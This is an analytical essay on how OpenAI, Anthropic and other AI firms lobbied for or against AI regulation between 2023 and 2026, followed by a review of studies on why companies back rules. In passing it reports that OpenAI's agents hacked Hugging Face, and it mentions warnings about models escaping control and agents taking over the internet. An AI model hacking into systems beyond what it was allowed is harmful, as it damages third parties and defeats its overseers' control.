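Altman had revived the comparison with the IAEA in February 2026 at a summit in India, where he called for safeguards "urgently", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June he took the idea to a lunch with G7 leaders. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that he was the first chief executive to speak. It also reported that Chris Lehane afterwards described a "coalescing" around the idea, but as OpenAI's head of global affairs he had an interest in presenting it as well supported.

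Altman set out the proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), a US-led forum of government representatives and independent experts would set standards and assess the capabilities and risks of AI. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

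This gives governments a reason to comply without an international police force. It also benefits OpenAI and a few other American companies, because the reward for compliance would be access to products they sell. The IAEA offers a similar bargain, helping countries with civilian nuclear power while it inspects their sites, but it doesn't belong to companies that build reactors. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the companies' offer if governments and civil society helped set the standards and could enforce them.

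Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed an agency with the power to stop a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three men wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before public release and wanted the United States to take the lead. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point".

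The companies disagreed about who should have the final word:

| Proposal | Compared with | Who would run it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Could block it from the start |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers | A body funded by industry, under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps a condition of market access later |
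| OpenAI, June blueprint | No single model | CAISI | Compulsory evaluation but no power to block |
| OpenAI (Altman), July op-ed | The IAEA | An international forum led by the United States | Could withhold models and markets from those who break the rules |

Axios reported that all three wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. That description fits Altman's forum better than OpenAI's plan for the United States, which would let a developer release a model against CAISI's advice.

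Agreement among rivals gives legislators some reason to think outside testing is practical, but less reason to think it is sufficient. The leading developers already voluntarily let CAISI test their models, so a law would add little to their costs. Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. OpenAI wanted to limit the duties to the most capable systems, which would spare most small companies, but Khan pointed out that this protection depends on a threshold OpenAI did not specify.

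The companies also had an immediate reason to want a law. In the five weeks before Hassabis published his plan, the US government had twice restricted or delayed new models because it feared cyberattacks, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI was therefore already under a kind of regulation, but one without published rules or deadlines.

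In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and asked for a consistent process. He also warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety plans, incident reports and audits, and against technical reviews that he thought federal experts should handle. OpenAI wanted states to pass similar laws until Congress acted, but not to experiment much further.

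### The White House Accord

The federal government adopted some of the companies' ideas but made them voluntary. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House to settle how the government would review new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials kept the rules private and that smaller developers objected. A month later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the rules. While the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how far officials followed the companies' advice.

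On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, accept outside audits and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

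The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

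None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and it only has to "aim" for the board meeting. The accord is still useful because journalists and employees can check whether the companies hired auditors.

The accord was better for OpenAI than the law it had requested because it contains no compulsory government evaluation and no penalties, but worse because it does not override state laws. Trump continued to oppose federal AI legislation, and at the end of September Congress was still at an impasse. The government had taken up auditing, which Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023, but by then several companies and many outside experts also supported the idea, so this is at most weak evidence that the government deferred to OpenAI.

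### Learning, opportunism or new risks

OpenAI's proposals became less strict as its models became more capable, which suggests that it was not mainly responding to risk. In 2023, when the models were comparatively weak, Altman wanted a regulator that could stop dangerous ones. In 2026 OpenAI warned that recursive self-improvement might become the defining safety problem of the next decade, yet it proposed an evaluator with no power to stop a model. New risks do help explain why it returned to the subject. By then the government was worried about cyberattacks, and OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

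OpenAI may also have learned that licensing was a bad idea, and its 2026 plan is better thought out than the testimony. CAISI was too small to license anything, and Washington's improvised restrictions gave every developer a reason to fear an official with an unlimited veto. But Altman had rejected prior approval a year before those restrictions, so they can't be the reason he changed his mind.

The timing fits opportunism better. Altman asked for licensing when senators were worried about safety, and for speed when a new administration cared most about China. OpenAI embraced the state laws after failing to get relief from them. It has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones since 2024, which counts against the idea that it simply says whatever its audience likes, but that preference also serves its commercial interest. The shift in 2025 looks mostly opportunistic. The return in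 2026 is harder to judge, because new state laws, improvised federal controls and serious incidents all came within about a year, and any of them could have made a national law attractive.

A federal bill that kept state laws in force until CAISI could carry out the evaluations would be a good test of OpenAI's sincerity. OpenAI would get the safety system it asked for but would have to wait for preemption. If it supported such a bill, and its leaders stopped funding campaigns against the sponsors of state laws, the case for its sincerity would be much stronger. If OpenAI held back a model even though CAISI had missed a deadline, that would also be evidence of sincerity.

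Internal records could show when OpenAI's managers changed their minds and what they were worried about. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. A class action over that hack is now before a California court and may force the company to disclose more.

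## Anthropic, 2024–2026: proposed laws and the leaked draft bill

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Anthropic's public requests for regulation have become stricter as its models have improved, while OpenAI's have become looser. In 2024 Anthropic gave qualified support to a California safety bill, in 2025 it backed laws that made developers publish their safety practices, and in June 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But the draft bill it privately gave to members of Congress that autumn was weaker than its public proposal on several important points.

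### The letters on SB 1047

In July 2024, Anthropic first wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI opposed. The online discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes its request that they concentrate on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would punish a company that caused a catastrophe but would not decide in advance which precautions the company had to take. Anthropic reasoned that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out the best precautions.

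This change would have weakened the bill, because deterrence works badly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If an accident would do $50 billion of damage and the developer is worth $10 billion, the developer can lose only a fifth of the damage.

Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter against the bill. He said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still described his feelings about the bill as mixed.

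Amodei gave a much fuller account in December 2026, in a statement that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalled that all the large AI companies hated the bill, and that he decided early on it would fail unless at least one of them stayed neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, and wrote several alternative versions and most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and, he thought, nearly succeeded. After Anthropic published its cautious letter of support, he telephoned the governor. He also said that an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

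Most of this happened in private, so Amodei's word is the only evidence for it. But the letter to Newsom was public, and Anthropic sent it while the bill could still become law and most of the industry was fighting it. Like BP in Washington State, Anthropic first bargained for softer terms. It then supported the bill, whereas BP took no position in early 2018.

### State laws and the proposed freeze

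SB 53, California's next attempt, required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. In its endorsement, Anthropic acknowledged that the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, and approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

Anthropic therefore gave up little by giving its endorsement, which makes the endorsement weak evidence of sincerity. The exemptions, however, make it hard to argue that the company wanted to burden start-ups. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice passed.

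Amodei says that Anthropic earlier drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that the sponsor had to compromise to keep one other large company neutral. He credits the law with making it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Anthropic's later support for stricter bills suggests that it did not back SB 53 to head off tougher regulation.

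Anthropic took a bigger risk when it opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Amodei argued against the freeze in the New York Times that June and asked for federal transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. The freeze would have spared both Anthropic and its rivals from state rules, and President Trump's allies wanted it.

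### A donation, a dropped pledge and a blacklisting

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It competes with Leading the Future, the committee that OpenAI's president helped fund. The donation shows that Anthropic wanted such candidates to win, and it could buy influence, but the sum was small for a company that raised $30 billion from investors that month.

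The same month, Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had followed since 2023. The company had promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The new policy no longer committed it to pause alone.

Amodei gave a partial defence in his June essay, writing that a fixed list of safety requirements can direct 95 per cent of a company's compliance effort to things that hardly matter while missing some of the largest risks. This is a good reason to revise the list, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. The better defence is that a company that acts alone loses customers to its rivals, which is the usual reason for wanting a law.

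Anthropic's change of policy is therefore consistent with its calls for regulation. It still damaged the company's credibility, because the promise was meant for exactly those times when competition made it hard to keep. Legislators had good reason afterwards to give Anthropic's voluntary commitments less weight than its position on binding laws.

Anthropic did make a large sacrifice in its dispute with the Pentagon, which also came to a head that February. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. That sacrifice was evidence of how Anthropic would let customers use its models, but not of what rules it would accept for itself. The dispute also gave Anthropic a strong reason to fear officials with wide discretion. Amodei believes parts of the government were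 hostile partly because Anthropic had campaigned for regulation.

### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, while it was fighting the blacklisting in court and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of the debate before Congress made a deal on preemption without the company.

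In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

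Covered developers would have to test their models for these dangers, publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law passing, each would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unedited risk report, question the company, work with its most capable models and publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risk correctly.

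A government agency could act on any of four findings:

1. The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic left open whether the agency should do this directly or have to sue first. In his accompanying essay, Amodei compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the plan, said the blocking power went beyond every existing proposal in Congress.

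Anthropic also said Congress should preempt state laws only if it passed a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework, and only on the specific matters that law covered. It said courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states.

The framework would have restricted Anthropic more than SB 53, since a regulator could have stopped the company's main product. But on the hardest question, how the government should block a model, Anthropic endorsed several options, so lawmakers could claim that almost any later bill with a blocking clause followed the framework.

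### The call to slow down

In late July, Anthropic and OpenAI backed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter by AI workers that Zuckerberg criticised. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but backing the letter did not commit Anthropic to any particular rule.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that AI agents beyond human control might take over the internet within six months, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a critical commentary from China. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, the leading companies to agree on common safety rules, and governments to negotiate international ones.

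At a conference three days later, Altman broadly agreed with Amodei but called it dangerous for a company to act responsibly only if its rivals did. Anthropic's February decision had left it open to this criticism. But Altman's alternative, that each company should look after its own safety, gives the most careful company no protection from the least careful. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

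### The FRONTIER Act

By then Congress already had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated in June 2026. Its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, review it every year and report on each new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the requirements for the plan closely followed existing state laws.

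Safety advocates liked the duties but not the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, and critics then used it as the standard for judging Anthropic's draft.

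### What Anthropic's draft contained

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger met all three of these conditions. It had to be foreseeable and imminent. It had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. And it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

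An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department would then have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Harm is foreseeable, but the government may struggle to show that it is imminent if nobody is known to be trying to make one. Under the June framework, the agency could act on a significant risk, and Anthropic mentioned imminence only as a reason to act faster.

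The threshold could also exclude serious harm. If a model were about to disable 300 hospitals at a cost of $3 million each, the damage would be $900 million, too little for the government to block the model unless it could show that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured. 陈 observes that no publicly known AI accident had reached the threshold.

Anthropic took the figures from California law, but California uses them for a different purpose, to determine which dangers a developer must assess and report. A high threshold does less damage in a reporting law, because a company that reports too little can correct its report later.

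The draft also dropped three of the framework's four grounds for action. If a developer gave its evaluator only two days and no access to its best model, the agency could, under the framework, stop further releases until the evaluator had done the job properly. The draft would instead require the government to prove an imminent catastrophe, even though the evaluator had no real chance to look for one.

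*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the text with the FRONTIER Act. The table combines that comparison with the terms of Anthropic's framework.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, perhaps licences and random assignment | Evaluators certify themselves and register | Standards or licensing requirements |
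| Who may suspend a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Does not bar state legislatures or courts from doing so |
| State laws on frontier AI | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override, including any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Override, with exceptions such as child safety |
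| Security and automated AI research | Covers both | Covers both, more fully than the FRONTIER Act | Weaker provisions |

### Would the draft have made a dangerous model harder to stop?

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would have stopped states from passing laws that let their courts halt a dangerous model, which they can do today. It would also have required the federal court to decide every question "without deference" to the government or the evaluators, and to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

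Calvin was right that the instruction was lopsided. Once the government had proved an imminent catastrophe, every consideration the instruction listed was a reason for the judge to refuse the order. Still, a judge would be unlikely to ignore the harm, since the government would have to prove it to win.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply and rejects the comparison. He argues that a factory accident is an ordinary harm that a regulator can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He notes that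 even workplace safety law allows a court to issue a temporary order before the employer hears about it. He wants the government to take a model down first and let the company challenge the order soon afterwards.

The government had already done something similar to Anthropic that summer, when it restricted the company's Fable and Mythos models without any published procedure. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, called that episode terrible and thought it had done lasting damage to foreign trust in American technology. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate argument for limiting official power, and it would also have been the first to benefit. The clause that stopped other agencies from suspending a model looks like a direct response to that episode. Cimino maintained that the draft left the government's other national security powers and its export controls intact, but the clause as Stanciuc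 describes it would have removed at least some of the discretion officials had used to restrict the models.

### Evaluators and preemption

Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Even without a bonus for a good report, an evaluator still wants the developer to hire it again.

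Anthropic had warned about this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its framework. It had suggested that the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random and pay them from a common fund. None of this would have been easy to put into practice by the time the law took effect, which may explain why the draft left it out. But the draft also did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators later, so the weakness would have lasted until Congress passed another law.

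The department could not define a safe model either. Hashim thought this indefensible, given that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, said a law that cancels state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

The draft would cancel laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. Under the test Anthropic set in June, this was acceptable only in exchange for a federal law as strong as the framework, and the draft was plainly weaker. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which would override much the same laws, because they thought it offered more in return.

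Cimino said the draft put the framework into legal language because a few congressional offices had asked for that. He promised to revise the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down its models. He was also willing to reconsider the damage threshold. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would accept. Anthropic was still circulating the draft in September, the month Amodei warned of runaway agents.

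David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft from the other side, saying it would cover start-ups. If Congress used the framework's thresholds, the law would cover very few of them. 陈 counted only five companies that met the thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A young company that spent more than $1 billion a year on research could qualify before it had any revenue, though it would hardly be a start-up in the usual sense. 陈 still shared part of Sacks's concern, because established developers could adapt to the rules at the lowest cost, while later entrants would face an expensive test as they grew.

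Sacks and the safety advocates both suspected Anthropic of acting in its own interest. The advocates had stronger evidence, because the draft protected developers more clearly from the government than from new competitors.

### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the change could revive AI legislation that had stalled under the Republicans. Amodei asked for:

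- internal risk assessments;
- compulsory testing and audits;
- outside evaluators inside the laboratories, with access like an employee's;
- government power to block risky work;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

He did not want a general pause.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, but the waiting period is a poor example of capture because it could hurt the leading company more than its followers. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and AI helps each produce a new generation of models every two months. The leader is one and a half generations ahead. If both must wait another two and a half months each time, a generation takes four and a half months, and the three-month lead is only two-thirds of a generation. The rule would favour the leader if officials enforced it mainly against companies trying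 to catch up, and it would favour any foreign developer that escaped it.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, raised a different objection, that a leading competitor should not set the pace for its industry. This would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Someone has to define a "much stronger" model, and a company that knows its own release plans could choose a definition that covers its rivals' next models but not its own. Amodei answers that the government would hold the power. But if legislators rely on Anthropic for the definitions, they will be deferring to it on the points where it has the most to gain. Anthropic can reasonably describe the danger and report its own test results, while an agency or scientists with no stake in the outcome choose the thresholds.

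*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose sharply on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have doubted that Congress would act. Still, the rise makes it hard to present the essay as a sacrifice.

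### Amodei's statement in December

A week later Amodei replied on X to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. He promised that the company would back bills containing the essay's five elements, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states could exceed. This reversed the leaked draft, in which federal law would have set a limit on what states could do.

He took responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic had packaged the draft to look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He also said he had not read the draft. He said that if the company had been making a major effort to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had spent weeks on SB 1047. He saw the draft as an early contribution to a long process, and said that Anthropic's policy team was also formalising his ideas about pacing, which took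 longer because they were so new.

The explanation is believable and matches Cimino's account of requests from congressional offices, but it is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Members of Congress who received the text could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not read it, and they could have put its clauses into a real bill. A company that wants legislators to rely on its expertise has to take as much care over a private draft as over a public essay.

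Amodei defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge will be more rigorous than one with unlimited power to block models, which does not have to follow a disciplined process and may become lax. He said Anthropic had learned from training and releasing models how a rule that sounds strict can be lenient in practice, and asked critics not to dismiss such arguments as self-interest.

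In his own June essay, he complained that drugs take seven or eight years to pass through regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse a drug without first going to court. The Federal Aviation Administration, his preferred model, likewise makes a manufacturer show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. The draft would instead have put the burden of proof on the government. Companies can challenge both agencies' decisions in court afterwards, so officials still have to justify them. His argument supports judicial review but does not show that a judge must approve every order in advance.

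Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what it published. Anthropic's known conduct on SB 1047, the proposed freeze and the state laws mostly supports him. The draft bill is an exception, and he had conceded this about preemption earlier in the same statement. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write legislative text again, and suggested it might be better to offer an informal framework that members of Congress could use to write their own bills.

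## What studies of many firms show about corporate support for regulation

DuPont, BP and Facebook are well known partly because their stories are dramatic, so they are a poor sample of the companies that have asked for regulation. Suppose 200 companies have asked for rules and 20 of them became famous. If 15 of the famous companies and 45 of the other 180 profited from the rules, someone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that 75 per cent of such companies profit, when the true share would be 30 per cent.

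Each famous case also has several possible causes. In 1986 DuPont had thin margins on CFCs, a research lead in substitutes, new calculations from its own scientists and good reason to fear strict American rules. There was no otherwise identical company without the research lead to compare it with, so nobody can say how much the lead contributed to its support for regulation. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing many companies that faced the same bill at the same time. Because the science and the national politics were the same for all of them, those factors cannot explain why some supported the bill and others fought it.

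### Companies whose rivals would pay more

Kennard compared companies' responses to the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009 in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). The bill would have raised energy costs for companies across the economy, yet some of them lobbied for it.

The aluminium industry split this way. Alcoa, which had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda bought electricity for its single smelter, in Missouri, from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

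Kennard's explanation is a version of raising rivals' costs. In her model, two companies sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. A rule raises their unit costs by different amounts. The company with the smaller increase loses some profit on each unit but gains customers from its rival. With two companies, its total profit rises only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own.

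The following example applies her equations to invented numbers. Before the rule, each company sells 10 million units at $10 each and has no production costs.

| Added cost per unit | Price | Company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1.00 for the company, $1.50 for its rival | $10.83 | $97 million | $87 million |
| $1.00 for the company, $3.00 for its rival | $11.33 | $107 million | $69 million |

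In the second row, the rule hurts the rival more, but the company still loses money and has no commercial reason to support it. A critic who shows only that a rule would burden a company's competitors more has therefore not shown that the company has a commercial reason to support it.

Foreign competitors make it harder for a company to gain from a national rule, because the rule does not add to their costs. If one foreign company also sells in the market, the domestic rival's added cost has to be more than three times the company's own for the company to gain. With two foreign companies, it has to be more than four times. DuPont's insistence on a worldwide limit for CFCs fits this reasoning.

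A company may not know in advance whether a regulation will help or hurt it. In 2004 Colorado voters approved a renewable electricity requirement that the state's largest utility, Xcel Energy, had opposed. Xcel then found that it could comply fairly easily and that the rule was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter version.

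To test the idea on a larger scale, Kennard collected data on 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it had both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. She estimated how much the bill would cost a company's competitors using two measures, the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and the share in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the samples to 2,722 companies for one measure and 531 for the other.

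Companies whose competitors were in coal areas were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure, which is a moderately large difference between companies, went with a rise of around 70 per cent in the probability of support. Because support was rare, the absolute rise was small, for example from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The carbon intensity of a company's own area made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that companies cared more about their costs relative to competitors than about their own costs alone.

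Share prices fit the same account. After the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did slightly worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of companies did better. Some investors apparently thought a costly law would help those companies.

Kennard calls her estimates purely correlational. Companies with competitors in coal areas may differ from others in ways she did not measure, and a company's recorded location may not be where it produces most of its goods. Her definition of support is also broad enough that it would include a company that endorsed the bill in public and lobbied to weaken it in private. Relative costs also do not easily explain sudden reversals, such as OpenAI's change of position on licensing within two years, because a company's factories and power contracts change slowly.

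Kennard's model does offer another explanation for some changes of position. A company that would gain from a rule has little reason to spend money lobbying for it when the government is hostile to it. Opponents still have to spend something, in case the supporters start lobbying again. Kennard gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, when oil companies lobbied hard against the Kyoto treaty and she found no significant pressure from companies that favored it. Companies should therefore call for regulation more often when a government already wants to regulate, even if their interests have stayed the same.

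According to the model, legislators can also end up with a weaker rule when they try to win over a bill's opponents by giving free permits to the companies with the highest costs. The permits make the bill cheaper overall, but they reduce the advantage that led other companies to support it.

### Telling support from hedging

A company's support for a rule can also be defensive, which Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, calls hedging. In his account, a company's strategy depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from regulation and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that expects to lose opposes a rule when the pressure is low and hedges when it is high, whereas a company he classes as a supporter expects to gain.

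If the pressure disappears, a hedger should go back to opposing the rule, because it never wanted one, while a real supporter should at least not fight it. Silence is weak evidence of hedging, since Kennard's model predicts that supporters will also go quiet under a hostile government. Active opposition is much stronger evidence. When OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025, after a change of administration, it behaved more like a hedger than like a supporter waiting for a better moment. BP's defence of Washington State's carbon market in 2024 looks more like support, although by then the company had free permits and had paid for improvements at its refinery.

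Meckling's test is hard to apply because both of its factors are managers' expectations, which outsiders usually have to guess from what the company does. An analyst who infers from a company's support for a rule that it felt under pressure, and then uses that pressure to explain the support, is reasoning in a circle. The analyst needs separate evidence, such as internal forecasts or what managers told investors at the time. DuPont's records come closest to providing this, because its managers later described to Maxwell and Briscoe what they had expected. Meckling's four strategies are also ideal types, so they help to classify a company but do not show how common each strategy is.

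In both accounts, a real supporter is a company that wants the law to pass because it will gain. Such a company is sincere in one sense, and legislators can rely on its support as long as the gain lasts, but it has no claim to moral authority. Kennard's results show that commercial interest matters, but they don't rule out other motives. A company that backed the 2009 bill on principle, against its own interests, would appear in her statistics only as a case that competitors' costs did not explain.

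### What voluntary action does to demand for a law

The effect of corporate behaviour on other people is easier to study because researchers can run experiments. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can weaken demand for a strict law among voters, environmental activists and government officials by restraining themselves a little.

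The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programme was either demanding, with containers made of 70 per cent recycled material, or modest, with 30 per cent. Either all the companies in the industry took part or only half did.

Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on the strict law, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. Malhotra (2019) gives results from simulations that the three researchers ran to see which side would prevail:

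| Voluntary programme | Simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed |
|---|---|
| None | 68 per cent |
| Modest, with every company taking part | 16 per cent |
| Demanding, with every company taking part | 4 per cent |

An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from the cheaper programme. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that outside bodies need to check what companies do.

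These percentages describe simulations, not the outcomes of real bills. Participants in the experiments also answered twice, which may have exaggerated the effect by drawing attention to what had changed. A voluntary programme can have the opposite effect if it alerts people to a problem they had not considered. Still, activists and officials responded in the same direction as ordinary voters, even though they know more about the subject and had more reason to be suspicious.

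If the results carry over to AI, the White House accord of September 2026 should reduce demand for a law, because six large companies signed it together. Anthropic's old promise to pause on its own should have had less effect. But people may judge the dangers of AI differently from those of plastic packaging, and the accord came at a time of strong public concern.

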